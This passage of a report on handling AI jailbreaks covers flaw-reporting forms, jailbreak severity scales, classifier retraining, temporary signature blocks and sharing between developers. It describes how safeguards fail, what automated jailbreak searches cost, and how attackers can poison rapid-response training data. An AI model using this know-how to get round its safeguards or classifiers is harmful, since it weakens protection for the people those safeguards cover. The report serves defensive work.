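Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source form released in July 2026 that turns one description of a flaw into a report that several organisations can use. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could exploit it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form doesn't accept the material and directs the reporter to the authorities. Other reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

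FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the affected model. Reporters can choose among them, or download the report and send it themselves. By default the system stores no reports on its own servers, so a breach would expose less than a breach of a full clearinghouse.

One of its routes sends reports to VINCE. Experts at CERT/CC and a related AI security team would review each report and, if it warranted action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. A jailbreak could then go through much the same process as a software flaw.

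FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its release. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the designers fixed confusing terms and added missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It doesn't pay reporters, grade their findings or protect them from lawsuits, so it does much more to help them find where to send a report and avoid duplicate forms than to give them a reason to report.

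An industry group has proposed a confidential exchange for security incidents and near misses involving AI agents, a related problem, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Proof of a jailbreak can itself be dangerous. A researcher can usually demonstrate a software flaw by making the target do something harmless, such as open a calculator. To prove that a jailbreak produces usable instructions for a weapon, the reporter has to obtain and share at least some of them. Ordinary e-mail is a bad way to send such instructions, and a general security analyst may be unable to judge them. Anthropic's fixed set of questions helps because participants don't have to invent dangerous requests.

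It is also harder to say exactly what has the flaw. A CVE number normally refers to particular versions of a program, but a company can change a hosted model's classifiers overnight without changing the model's name. The same prompt may also work only some of the time. A useful report therefore records when the tests took place and how many attempts succeeded. OpenAI's public programme already requires prompt injections to work at least half the time.

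An embargo usually ends when a patch is ready, but a jailbreak may have no clear point at which it is fixed. A developer might cut a technique's success rate from 80% to 2% and reasonably call it fixed, while a patient attacker could still use it. The parties would have to agree in advance on the success rate that counts as a repair, and on a date for publishing a general description even if the developer hasn't reached that rate.

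Publication is also less useful to customers. Customers who read an advisory about ordinary software can install a patch, but customers of a hosted model have nothing to install. Other developers need the technical details, and they can get them privately. The public mainly needs to know how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies respond, and a clearinghouse can publish that without releasing any prompts.

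## Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

Some of the reports a unit receives describe emergencies, but many can wait. 0DIN, a bug bounty for AI flaws, gets hundreds of submissions a month and sorts them with a scoring formula. A unit with a small staff has to sort its reports in a similar way before it starts repairs. Suppose 20 reports are waiting, one of them critical, and each repair takes two working days. If staff take the reports in order of arrival, they will finish the critical one after 21 days on average. If they grade all the reports first, at an hour apiece, and then start with the critical one, they will finish it after four and a half days, and the other reports will wait a few days longer.

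An organisation can sort its own queue of jailbreaks with any private scale, but private scales cause problems when a developer, an outside tester and a government have to agree about the same jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* warns that organisations without a common method may rate one jailbreak differently, and spend scarce time on minor problems while serious ones wait. Incentives can also push ratings apart. A developer that wants to avoid false positives has a reason to call a jailbreak minor, while officials have a reason to call it serious, because they take the blame if an attack succeeds but lose much less if a model goes offline. After such a disagreement led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, according to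 Quartz (2026).

Developers' own test results were little help. FAR.AI notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that these results usually compared a model's safeguards with the previous version's, which shows whether they improved but not whether they are good enough.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

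- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners. The top score of 4 is for answers that match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
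- Discoverability is how easily attackers can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes specialists months to find scores zero.

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting models. If a jailbroken model produces twenty exploits and only two work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker needs expertise to identify the two that work.

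A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, and the scoring stops there. Staff can therefore start by trying the same task with existing tools, and skip the other three axes if those tools do just as well. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials already teach it.

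Graders may use their judgement to raise the level above the one set by the total, but never to lower it. Besides the narrow technique that exposes a critical flaw, Anthropic mentions two other cases for raising it: jailbreaks that will take a long time to repair, and jailbreaks that become more dangerous in combination with others that are still open. A difficult repair is a good reason to start early, even though the difficulty doesn't change what an attacker can do today.

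Because graders add the scores, a jailbreak that gives a large capability gain but is hard to find can get the same total as one that gives a modest gain but is widely available online. This is defensible if each point multiplies the risk. For example, if each point doubled the risk, two more points for capability gain would offset two fewer for discoverability. But Anthropic based the scale on its own experience and its partners' comments, so how to weight the axes is still a matter of judgement.

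Grades also go out of date. If somebody leaks a confidential jailbreak, its discoverability jumps from zero to the maximum, and a unit that had graded it medium has to notice the leak and grade it again.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026, with supporting statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware found it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. Graders score four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Graders then combine the results into a final rating from low to critical.

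| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it throughout | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
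| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The same jailbreak can score very differently on ease of discovery and ease of deployment. For example, if UK AISI's $330 automated attack worked on cyber safeguards, it would score at or near zero for ease of discovery because it took months to develop, but someone with a finished copy might need little skill to use it.

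For the top capability-gain score, the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, whereas Anthropic compares the jailbroken model's answers with an expert's work. A jailbreak could bypass all of a weak model's safeguards and still give attackers nothing new. Such a jailbreak would presumably score zero, because the Forum treats capability gain as the most important component and uses it to limit the effect of the others. But two graders could easily disagree about a model that is only slightly better than existing tools.

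The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime. It also plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk.

A simple count of agreements would make the first test too easy. Suppose that two graders each give a zero to 80% of reports. Even if they assigned zeros at random, they would agree on whether a report deserved a zero 68% of the time, because both would give a zero in 64% of cases and neither would in 4%. An agreement rate of 70% would therefore mean very little. The Forum would learn more from a set of jailbreaks spread evenly across the levels.

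### CNAS's four axes

CNAS proposed its own axes in June 2026, before either industry scale, for American officials to use:

- Universality runs from a single prompt, through many prompts in one subject, to many prompts across several subjects.
- Depth is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, for a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting answers are, from minor or already available help to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
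- Diffusion is how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak. At one end only a single sophisticated team can, and at the other someone has published the exact prompt.

| | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly covered by diffusion |
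| How easy it is to obtain | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Whether it works through long tasks | No separate axis | No separate component | Depth |
| Subjects | Cyber only | Cyber only | Any |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | No overall score |

Depth is the most useful addition to the industry scales. UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but extending it to long agentic tasks took days. The first version might get the model to write a piece of attack code, while the extended version could get it to carry out much of an attack. Graders can account for this difference under capability gain or ease of use, but they might not do so consistently without a separate score for depth.

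CNAS's axes also apply to biological and chemical weapons. But they don't produce an overall grade, so two officials could rate a jailbreak the same on all four axes and still disagree about whether it was an emergency.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic and the Forum both measure capability gain against what attackers can already do on the day of grading, so the baseline changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021.

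If somebody had jailbroken a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it, the jailbreak would have been serious, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could have found the flaw then. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

The software flaw has a separate score. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* reports that it was rated 10.0, the maximum, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. That score describes what attackers can do with the flaw, while a CJS level describes what the jailbreak adds, which is now nothing. An unpatched server is still in danger, but blocking the jailbreak wouldn't protect it.

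This is a good way to direct scarce staff. Attackers can already pay black-market services to flood a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do no more than that can wait. The moving baseline also fits how Anthropic decides what to block. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while letting defenders use it to find many of the others. If graders treated every discovery of a vulnerability as severe, they would push the company to block work that mainly helps defenders.

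The Forum leaves jailbreaks graded zero to a platform's ordinary policies and to standard security ratings, and doesn't treat the grade as proof that they are harmless. A unit still needs somebody to handle these cases, or nobody will look at the reports again.

### When other models catch up

A jailbreak's grade can fall because the baseline has moved, even though no one is safer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In 410 attempts, it developed complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser 50 times, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. On a harder internal test, the rates were 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos.

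Fable 5 is a restricted version of Mythos. In June 2026, a jailbreak that unlocked Fable 5's full ability to write exploits would have made most attackers much more capable. By the autumn, a grader who counted Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an existing tool could have scored the same jailbreak much lower, perhaps at zero. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and was campaigning for regulation at the time, and which would also benefit from low grades for jailbreaks of its own models.

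Defenders of the moving baseline can fairly reply that repairing Fable 5 won't stop an attacker who has GLM-5.3. But many attackers can't easily switch to GLM-5.3, because running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware and some skill. Mitchell reports that under Anthropic's scale a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack needs. Graders should therefore compare the expertise, time and resources an attack would take with each model, as well as what each model can do.

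Counting a rival's model in the baseline of existing tools is harder to justify when that model has its own safeguards. Suppose two companies' models can give the same dangerous help, and each has an unfixed jailbreak. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both will rate the severity of their own jailbreak at zero and neither will fix it, even though attackers would lose the help altogether if both did.

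This could happen in practice because safeguards vary widely between models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the search had cost more than $14,200 on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding one. If cheaply jailbroken models count towards the baseline, the least protected capable model determines that baseline for everyone.

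Anthropic's draft refers to "publicly deployed resources" but doesn't settle what counts as one. A reasonable rule would include open-weight models, since nobody can recall them, and exclude anything a hosted model does only after a jailbreak, since its developer might fix that next week.

Small gains can also add up. If each of five successive jailbreaks makes attackers 20% more productive than the last, no grader sees more than a modest improvement, but attackers end up about two and a half times as productive as at the start. A unit can guard against this by also grading each jailbreak against the tools available on a fixed date. The grade against current tools would decide the order of repairs, and the fixed-date grade would show how much dangerous help is available in total.

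Older scales have no moving baseline. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of ten, based on the share of vendors affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to (30%) and the quality of the answers (30%). In 0DIN's worked example, a technique that affects three of five vendors scores 6.95, and it would gain at least another point if it affected all five. On a moving baseline, the same spread could lower the grade, because each company could argue that the others' models already give the same answers. 0DIN's approach is better at identifying weaknesses the whole industry shares, but it could give a high score to a trivial request that every model answers.

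The Frontier Model Forum recognised this difficulty in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which called the "baselining challenge" in risk assessment an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry.

### Who does the grading

According to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), Anthropic designed its scale to measure the cyber jailbreaks that researchers submit through HackerOne, and it reviews those submissions. The company therefore rates jailbreaks on its own scale and also has to pay to fix them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is sceptical of a company drafting rules for its whole industry. It agrees with Anthropic that the June jailbreak was minor, but admits that it knows very little about the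 details.

A developer that wants a low grade can get around the rule against lowering a level by scoring capability gain at zero, which ends the process without any need to overrule the total. That score depends on which tools the grader counts as available and how well those tools do the same task, and outsiders can rarely check either.

Every grade of zero should come with the name of the existing tool, the date and a record of that tool doing the same task, so that an outside specialist could repeat the comparison. If the two graders disagreed, the unit could work from the higher grade until they agreed, since a few days of unnecessary effort usually do less harm than a serious jailbreak left open. A government can also hold part of the evidence, because its intelligence agencies may know what attackers already have. CNAS wants the American centre and the National Security Agency to meet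 model providers every month to follow the balance between attack and defence, and the participants could also use those meetings to keep an agreed list of baseline tools.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that companies shouldn't own the scale on which others judge their models, and that an independent standards body should maintain it. Its author helped found a rival scoring project, AIVSS, and recommends that it host the scale, but companies do have the conflict of interest he describes. He also fears that every developer and regulator will end up with its own scale. The Forum's framework reduces that risk among its members but doesn't make the grading independent.

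His other warning comes from software security, where CVSS scores for years determined how quickly US federal agencies had to repair flaws. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that system with one that takes more account of circumstances, such as whether attackers are already using a flaw. Jailbreak grades also take too little account of circumstances. A technique that works on a customer-service chatbot is far more dangerous on an agent that can change a company's live systems, yet it may get the same grade in both places.

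The developer usually can't see everything a customer has connected to its model, so customers will have to judge part of a jailbreak's severity themselves. But the developer can search its own traffic for signs that people are using the jailbreak. A medium-severity jailbreak that criminals are using today may need attention before a high-severity one that only a trusted reporter knows about, and graders can move it up the queue under the rule that lets them raise a level.

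## Fixing a jailbreak once it is known

Staff use the grade to decide which jailbreak to repair first. A full repair has seven steps: staff reproduce the jailbreak, contain it, generate variants of it, retrain a safeguard on them, measure the effect on ordinary traffic, release the new version in stages, and keep the case as a permanent test. They usually retrain a classifier rather than the main model. Piet, Chow and colleagues point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

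### Reproducing and containing the jailbreak

Staff start by running the reported prompt on the same version of the product, with the same safeguards, and recording how often it works. They need more than a few attempts, because if a jailbreak works one time in five, staff who stopped after three attempts would wrongly dismiss about half of such reports.

These organisations also need to find out which layer of defence failed. In one trial, a programming error let extra text through even though the classifier had already flagged the harmful answer, so retraining the classifier would not have fixed the problem.

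Containment limits the damage while the full repair is under way. Staff can close the accounts of people who are using the jailbreak for harm, and add a temporary block. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco creates such blocks with signatures, which are rules that match telltale patterns in a prompt's text. Cisco writes them in YARA, a tool originally used to identify malware. Before releasing a rule, staff can run it against all their stored prompts to see which harmless ones it would block, whereas a retrained classifier's behaviour is much harder to predict.

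A signature covers only the patterns its author thought of. It works best on jailbreaks that people copy from a template, and an attacker who rewords the prompt may get past it the same day. A unit should therefore give each temporary rule an expiry date. Otherwise managers may treat the incident as closed once the rule is in place and leave the repair unfinished.

### Learning from a few examples

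A classifier needs many more examples than a single report provides before it can block a whole class of jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model generate the rest, and built a benchmark to test this. They used six known jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each behind a classifier that screened requests. The defender saw a few successful attacks of each kind and updated the defence. The researchers then measured how often new attacks of the same kind succeeded, how often altered versions of each strategy did, and how many harmless requests the system refused.

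All five methods compared began with a language model writing about 1,000 variants of each jailbreak strategy. The variants imitated the example but asked for different harmful things.

| Method | How it uses the examples | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A model writes rules that match the attacks | Very well on familiar attacks, much worse on altered ones |
| Retrained classifier | The request classifier trains on attacks and harmless requests | Best on both, with the fewest extra refusals |
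| Similarity scores | A simple statistical model learns from numerical summaries of the prompts | Clearly worse on altered attacks |
| Examples in context | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks beside each new request | Lost less on altered attacks than text patterns did |
| Added reminder | The system appends a safety reminder to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

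After being retrained on one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of altered ones by 93.6%. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before, about four would still get through if they were familiar and about 64 if they were altered, so a patient attacker could still succeed.

When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, familiar and altered combined. When they trained it on 1,000 generated variants per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants lowered the success rate by about 40%.

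Some variants were useless. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but came out as a request for a device to warn the community of an emergency. If many such mistakes stay in the training data labelled "harmful", the classifier may learn to block harmless requests, so someone should check a sample of the variants.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) also suggests that training on a few examples can greatly improve a detector. Its detectors, built for models that read images as well as text, missed an unfamiliar kind of attack spread over several messages, but improved sharply after training on five to ten examples. The test set had only 100 cases.

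A unit still needs a source for the first example, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes an automatic one. When the check on a request misses a jailbreak but the check on the answer catches it, the system stores the prompt for a later update. This takes almost none of the analysts' time, but it can't collect jailbreaks that get past both checks, which are the ones that do harm.

Peng and colleagues don't claim that rapid response is enough for every kind of misuse. For it to work, the developer has to notice a new jailbreak before people do serious harm with it, which is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to attackers'. The developer also needs procedures for testing and releasing updates quickly. Above all, a single failure must not be catastrophic, so the approach suits misuse that requires long, repeated access to a jailbroken model.

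The benchmark takes the first condition for granted by assuming that the defender can recognise harmful answers after the model has sent them. The researchers also prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection probably helped keep the number of extra refusals low.

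### Teaching a classifier what to let through

A classifier that sees only attacks in a new style may learn to block the style itself. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor, where two of them work, tries to prevent this. For each new threat, its system generates about 4,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless but similar in style or subject to the harmful ones. When the threat is requests for help with gambling, for instance, the harmless examples include requests for material that discourages it.

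Sangfor found that its classifier blocked too much for some threats and too little for others. On one new style of jailbreak, it caught 97% of harmful requests but blocked 67% of harmless ones. On gambling, it caught only 43% of harmful requests. Sangfor's system therefore tests the current classifier on the new examples and keeps every example the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about. It adds a smaller number of easy examples, with proportionally more of whichever type, harmful or harmless, the classifier already handles well.

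After retraining, the classifier caught 98% of harmful requests in the jailbreak test and 99% in the gambling test. It wrongly blocked 1.7% of harmless requests in the jailbreak test and 1.5% in the gambling test. When the researchers reversed the balance of easy examples for gambling, it wrongly blocked 8% of harmless requests.

These percentages come from test sets for particular threats, so they don't show how many ordinary customers would notice the change. To measure this, staff have to run the new version on a large, very accurately labelled sample of normal traffic. Suppose the unit wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but 0.5% of the requests labelled harmless are really attacks. A perfect classifier would appear to have a rate of 0.5%, so staff would reject it. Swanda and colleagues make the same point about labels. They combine several models' judgements with human review, giving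 priority to borderline cases and to requests blocked in real traffic.

### Releasing in stages and testing again

Cisco's system, as Swanda and colleagues describe it, borrows much of its design from antivirus software. Every night it collects new research papers and security reports and gives each a priority score from zero to five. The importance of the attack technique and the credibility of the source each count twice as much as the models affected and the ease of carrying out the attack. Human analysts review the highest-scoring reports, and a language model drafts the first summary. Cisco can therefore prepare a defence before an attack appears in its customers' traffic, though analysts may never see a report that the formula underrates.

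Analysts turn a new technique into a temporary rule and a program that generates training examples. A central database holds these examples along with public datasets, labels, and customers' prompts where they allow it. The system runs the current and upcoming versions of the defence on the stored prompts so that staff can examine the cases where the results differ.

Cisco installs each new version alongside the one already in use, which it never edits. The new version first runs in shadow mode, analysing live requests without blocking any. If the results look acceptable, Cisco moves customers over gradually, and can move them back if something goes wrong. The process takes several days to weeks. Swanda and colleagues justify this caution by citing security vendors' updates that broke customers' systems, including one from CrowdStrike in July 2024.

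Shadow mode shows that a new version flags more requests, but someone still has to check whether the extra flags are correct. Customers who haven't moved to the new version remain exposed, so the temporary rule should stay until they have all switched. Swanda and colleagues give no figures for how many attacks the system stops or how long a typical repair takes. Their paper is a useful description of the engineering, but it is not evidence that it works better than other approaches.

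After the release, the case and its variants should become permanent tests. Sangfor releases an update automatically only if the classifier scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score, called F1, falls when the classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

Sangfor compares each version only with the one before, so a score could fall by 20 points over four releases without breaking the rule. This didn't happen in the published results, where every earlier threat still scored above 96 after six updates. A fixed minimum score would still be safer.

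Staff should also repeat the tests when the main model changes. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports a related experiment on prompt injection that patched the instructions AI agents follow. The patches cut failures from 13 to three in 30 runs. In one of the remaining failures, the patch was correct but the model did not follow it.

### Why classifiers need regular retraining

A classifier can become less effective even if nobody reports a new jailbreak. To measure this, Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from real conversations, all dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forum posts collected by Shen and colleagues, which Piet's team sorted again by hand. The team partly simulated the other 3,000 by drawing from 76 prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes on a given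 day.

The researchers trained a classifier on the first month and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They compared it with classifiers that they retrained every week, and got these averages:

| Classifier | Jailbreaks missed when it blocks 0.1% of harmless requests | Jailbreaks missed when it blocks 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 4.2% | 2.0% |
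| Retrained weekly, with labels from people | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly, with its own labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the last case, each week's classifier labelled the new requests, and the next week's classifier trained on those labels. This worked as well as having people label everything, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for one week's classifier to detect the next week's jailbreaks.

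The self-labelling classifier worked only with enough human-labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. When people had labelled just one week of data instead of a month, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining, at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Monthly retraining barely helped, since a classifier trained on the same week and never updated missed 4.5%.

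Self-labelling also fails when an attack is unlike any in the classifier's training data. The team therefore built a second system, called active monitoring. It takes conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question, and tries the jailbreak on a small model with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak.

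On two automated attacks that were missing from the data, active monitoring caught 79% and 51% of the attempts that produced harmful answers, while the continually retrained classifier caught 14% and 10%. On the ordinary data, active monitoring missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless requests a day would have 100,000 false alarms daily. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to alert analysts to new threats. The analysts would probably need software to group the alarms first.

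Automatic detection of new threats can also fail unnoticed. Ming and colleagues tested another adaptive classifier that starts learning only when requests look unusual. It never started learning for two of Sangfor's six test threats, both misinformation in ordinary language. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm to warn staff when the mix of incoming attacks has changed enough that the classifier needs recalibration.

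The 2023 data come from a time when many people copied jailbreaks from websites. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, but skilled attackers now do. A classifier that nobody updates would probably lose accuracy at least as fast today, but it is much less certain that a classifier could safely label its own training data.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It shows that attackers can get corrupted examples into a rapid-response system's training data, making the classifier block chosen harmless requests or miss jailbreaks. Rapid response is already in use, including in Anthropic's safeguards. A unit can reduce the risk of corrupted data by having a person check the examples before training, and by keeping a test set that never takes in new traffic. Sangfor requires human confirmation of every new threat partly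 to make its system harder to corrupt.

### How fast a repair can be

Sangfor's results are the best evidence from 2026 that rapid response can work in a commercial product. Its staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Generating the training data takes about five hours, checking it takes three, and training the classifier takes six, for a total of 16 hours. Some threats need another eight hours of corrective training. The same work used to take 40 to 90 hours by hand.

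Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and the system dealt with 14 of them. Staff had previously managed three or four a month. At that rate, about half of the 15 would still have been waiting after two months. The updates also worked against attacks that the researchers had recreated from published papers and kept out of the training data, scoring 92 to 97. This supports the finding in *Rapid Response* that a classifier can generalise beyond the examples it sees.

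But updating the classifier for one threat helped little with the next. Sangfor's first five updates raised the classifier's score on the sixth threat, another jailbreak technique, only from 58 to 69. The update aimed at that technique raised it to 97.

The 16 hours also exclude the time before somebody noticed the threat and the review before release. Sangfor's classifier has only 1.7 billion parameters, so retraining is quick. Some of the 15 threats were new subjects to block rather than jailbreaks, and the figures come from the company. Still, Ming and colleagues show that a well-equipped unit no longer needs weeks of manual labelling for a typical repair.

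### The price of speed

Lowering a classifier's threshold is faster than any retraining, but it can cost a lot in false positives. The results from *JailbreaksOverTime* show how much. Suppose that a service gets ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts:

| Classifier | Attempts caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, normal threshold | 958 | About 10,000 |
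| Trained once, lower threshold | 980 | About 100,000 |
| Retrained weekly, normal threshold | 997 | About 10,000 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches 22 more jailbreak attempts but blocks 90,000 more harmless requests. Retraining the classifier catches 39 more attempts and blocks hardly any more harmless requests. A unit should therefore treat a lower threshold as a temporary measure and set a date for replacing it with a better classifier.

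Replacing a broad block with a more precise one can take weeks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because making the classifier more precise first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Until an update in August, people asking about their lab results often got a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, consulting experts inside and outside the company, building new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced the number of biology requests passed to the less capable model by about 85%.

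A narrow patch blocks fewer legitimate requests but is easier for attackers to get around. *Rapid Response* found that text patterns, which did very well on familiar attacks, lost much of their advantage when the attacks changed. A retrained classifier can also be too narrow if all its training examples come from one report. Anthropic accepted more false positives when it fixed the jailbreak reported in June with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

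Anthropic also tried to avoid the choice by not telling users that Fable 5 restricted help with developing advanced AI models. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said hidden safeguards can be narrower, so it could release them quickly with very few false positives. After strong criticism from researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Hidden safeguards may slow attackers down, but honest users can't report a mistaken block they don't know about.

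How widely a unit blocks should depend on the jailbreak's grade. For a critical jailbreak, the unit should block widely at once and accept complaints while it trains something more precise. For a minor one, a narrow rule is usually enough until the next scheduled retraining.

### Jailbreaks without a quick repair

Some repairs fail because the unit can't produce good training data. The one threat Sangfor's system couldn't handle was an attack in a language with little written material for AI models to learn from. The models that generate training examples are weak in such languages, and after two failed attempts the company passed the problem to its staff. The system also handles only single requests and exchanges, so a jailbreak that develops over a long conversation needs a different process.

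In other cases, no classifier can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones by their content. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with similar work could come from a drug company or a poisoner. For this reason, Fable 5 still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design after the August update, and Anthropic plans to give researchers access through a separate approval process. Checking who is asking takes longer to set up than a new classifier, and it creates accounts that attackers will want to steal.

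Davies said in February 2025 that attacks through fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further, and through corrupted training data might be much harder to deal with than jailbreaks. Blocking one prompt doesn't remove what the model has learned in training, so the developer may have to find the bad data and retrain the model, or go back to an earlier version.

While work on a lasting repair continues, the unit can keep a broad block in place, limit the affected function to approved users, or withdraw the function entirely. All three drive away customers, so managers should agree in advance how long each may last and who can extend it.

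## Sharing jailbreak information between companies and governments

An attacker blocked by one company can try another company's model, and many of the attacks in Gray Swan's competitions worked on more than one model. A developer that fixes a jailbreak without telling anyone may therefore leave its competitors' products vulnerable to the same attack.

Sharing mainly shortens the time that units take to learn of a jailbreak. Suppose four developers have the same weakness, and each would take 12 days on average to notice it alone. If the chance of noticing is the same every day, and whoever notices first tells the others immediately, all four will know after three days on average. With another three days for the repair, the average exposure time falls from 15 days to six. The benefit is smaller if most jailbreaks work on only one developer's model. If 30% work on all four models and the rest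 work on just one, the average falls only to about 12 days.

The example also assumes that all four developers search equally well. In practice, a company with weak monitoring will learn a lot from its competitors and have little to tell them, while the company with the best monitoring will mostly give information away.

Companies can also warn each other about particular attackers, which helps even when an attacker's technique doesn't work on other companies' models. But such warnings may have to be very fast. The criminals who stole model keys from an AI vendor attacked their other targets within four days, so a warning sent a week later would have helped none of those targets.

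### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information about the most capable AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

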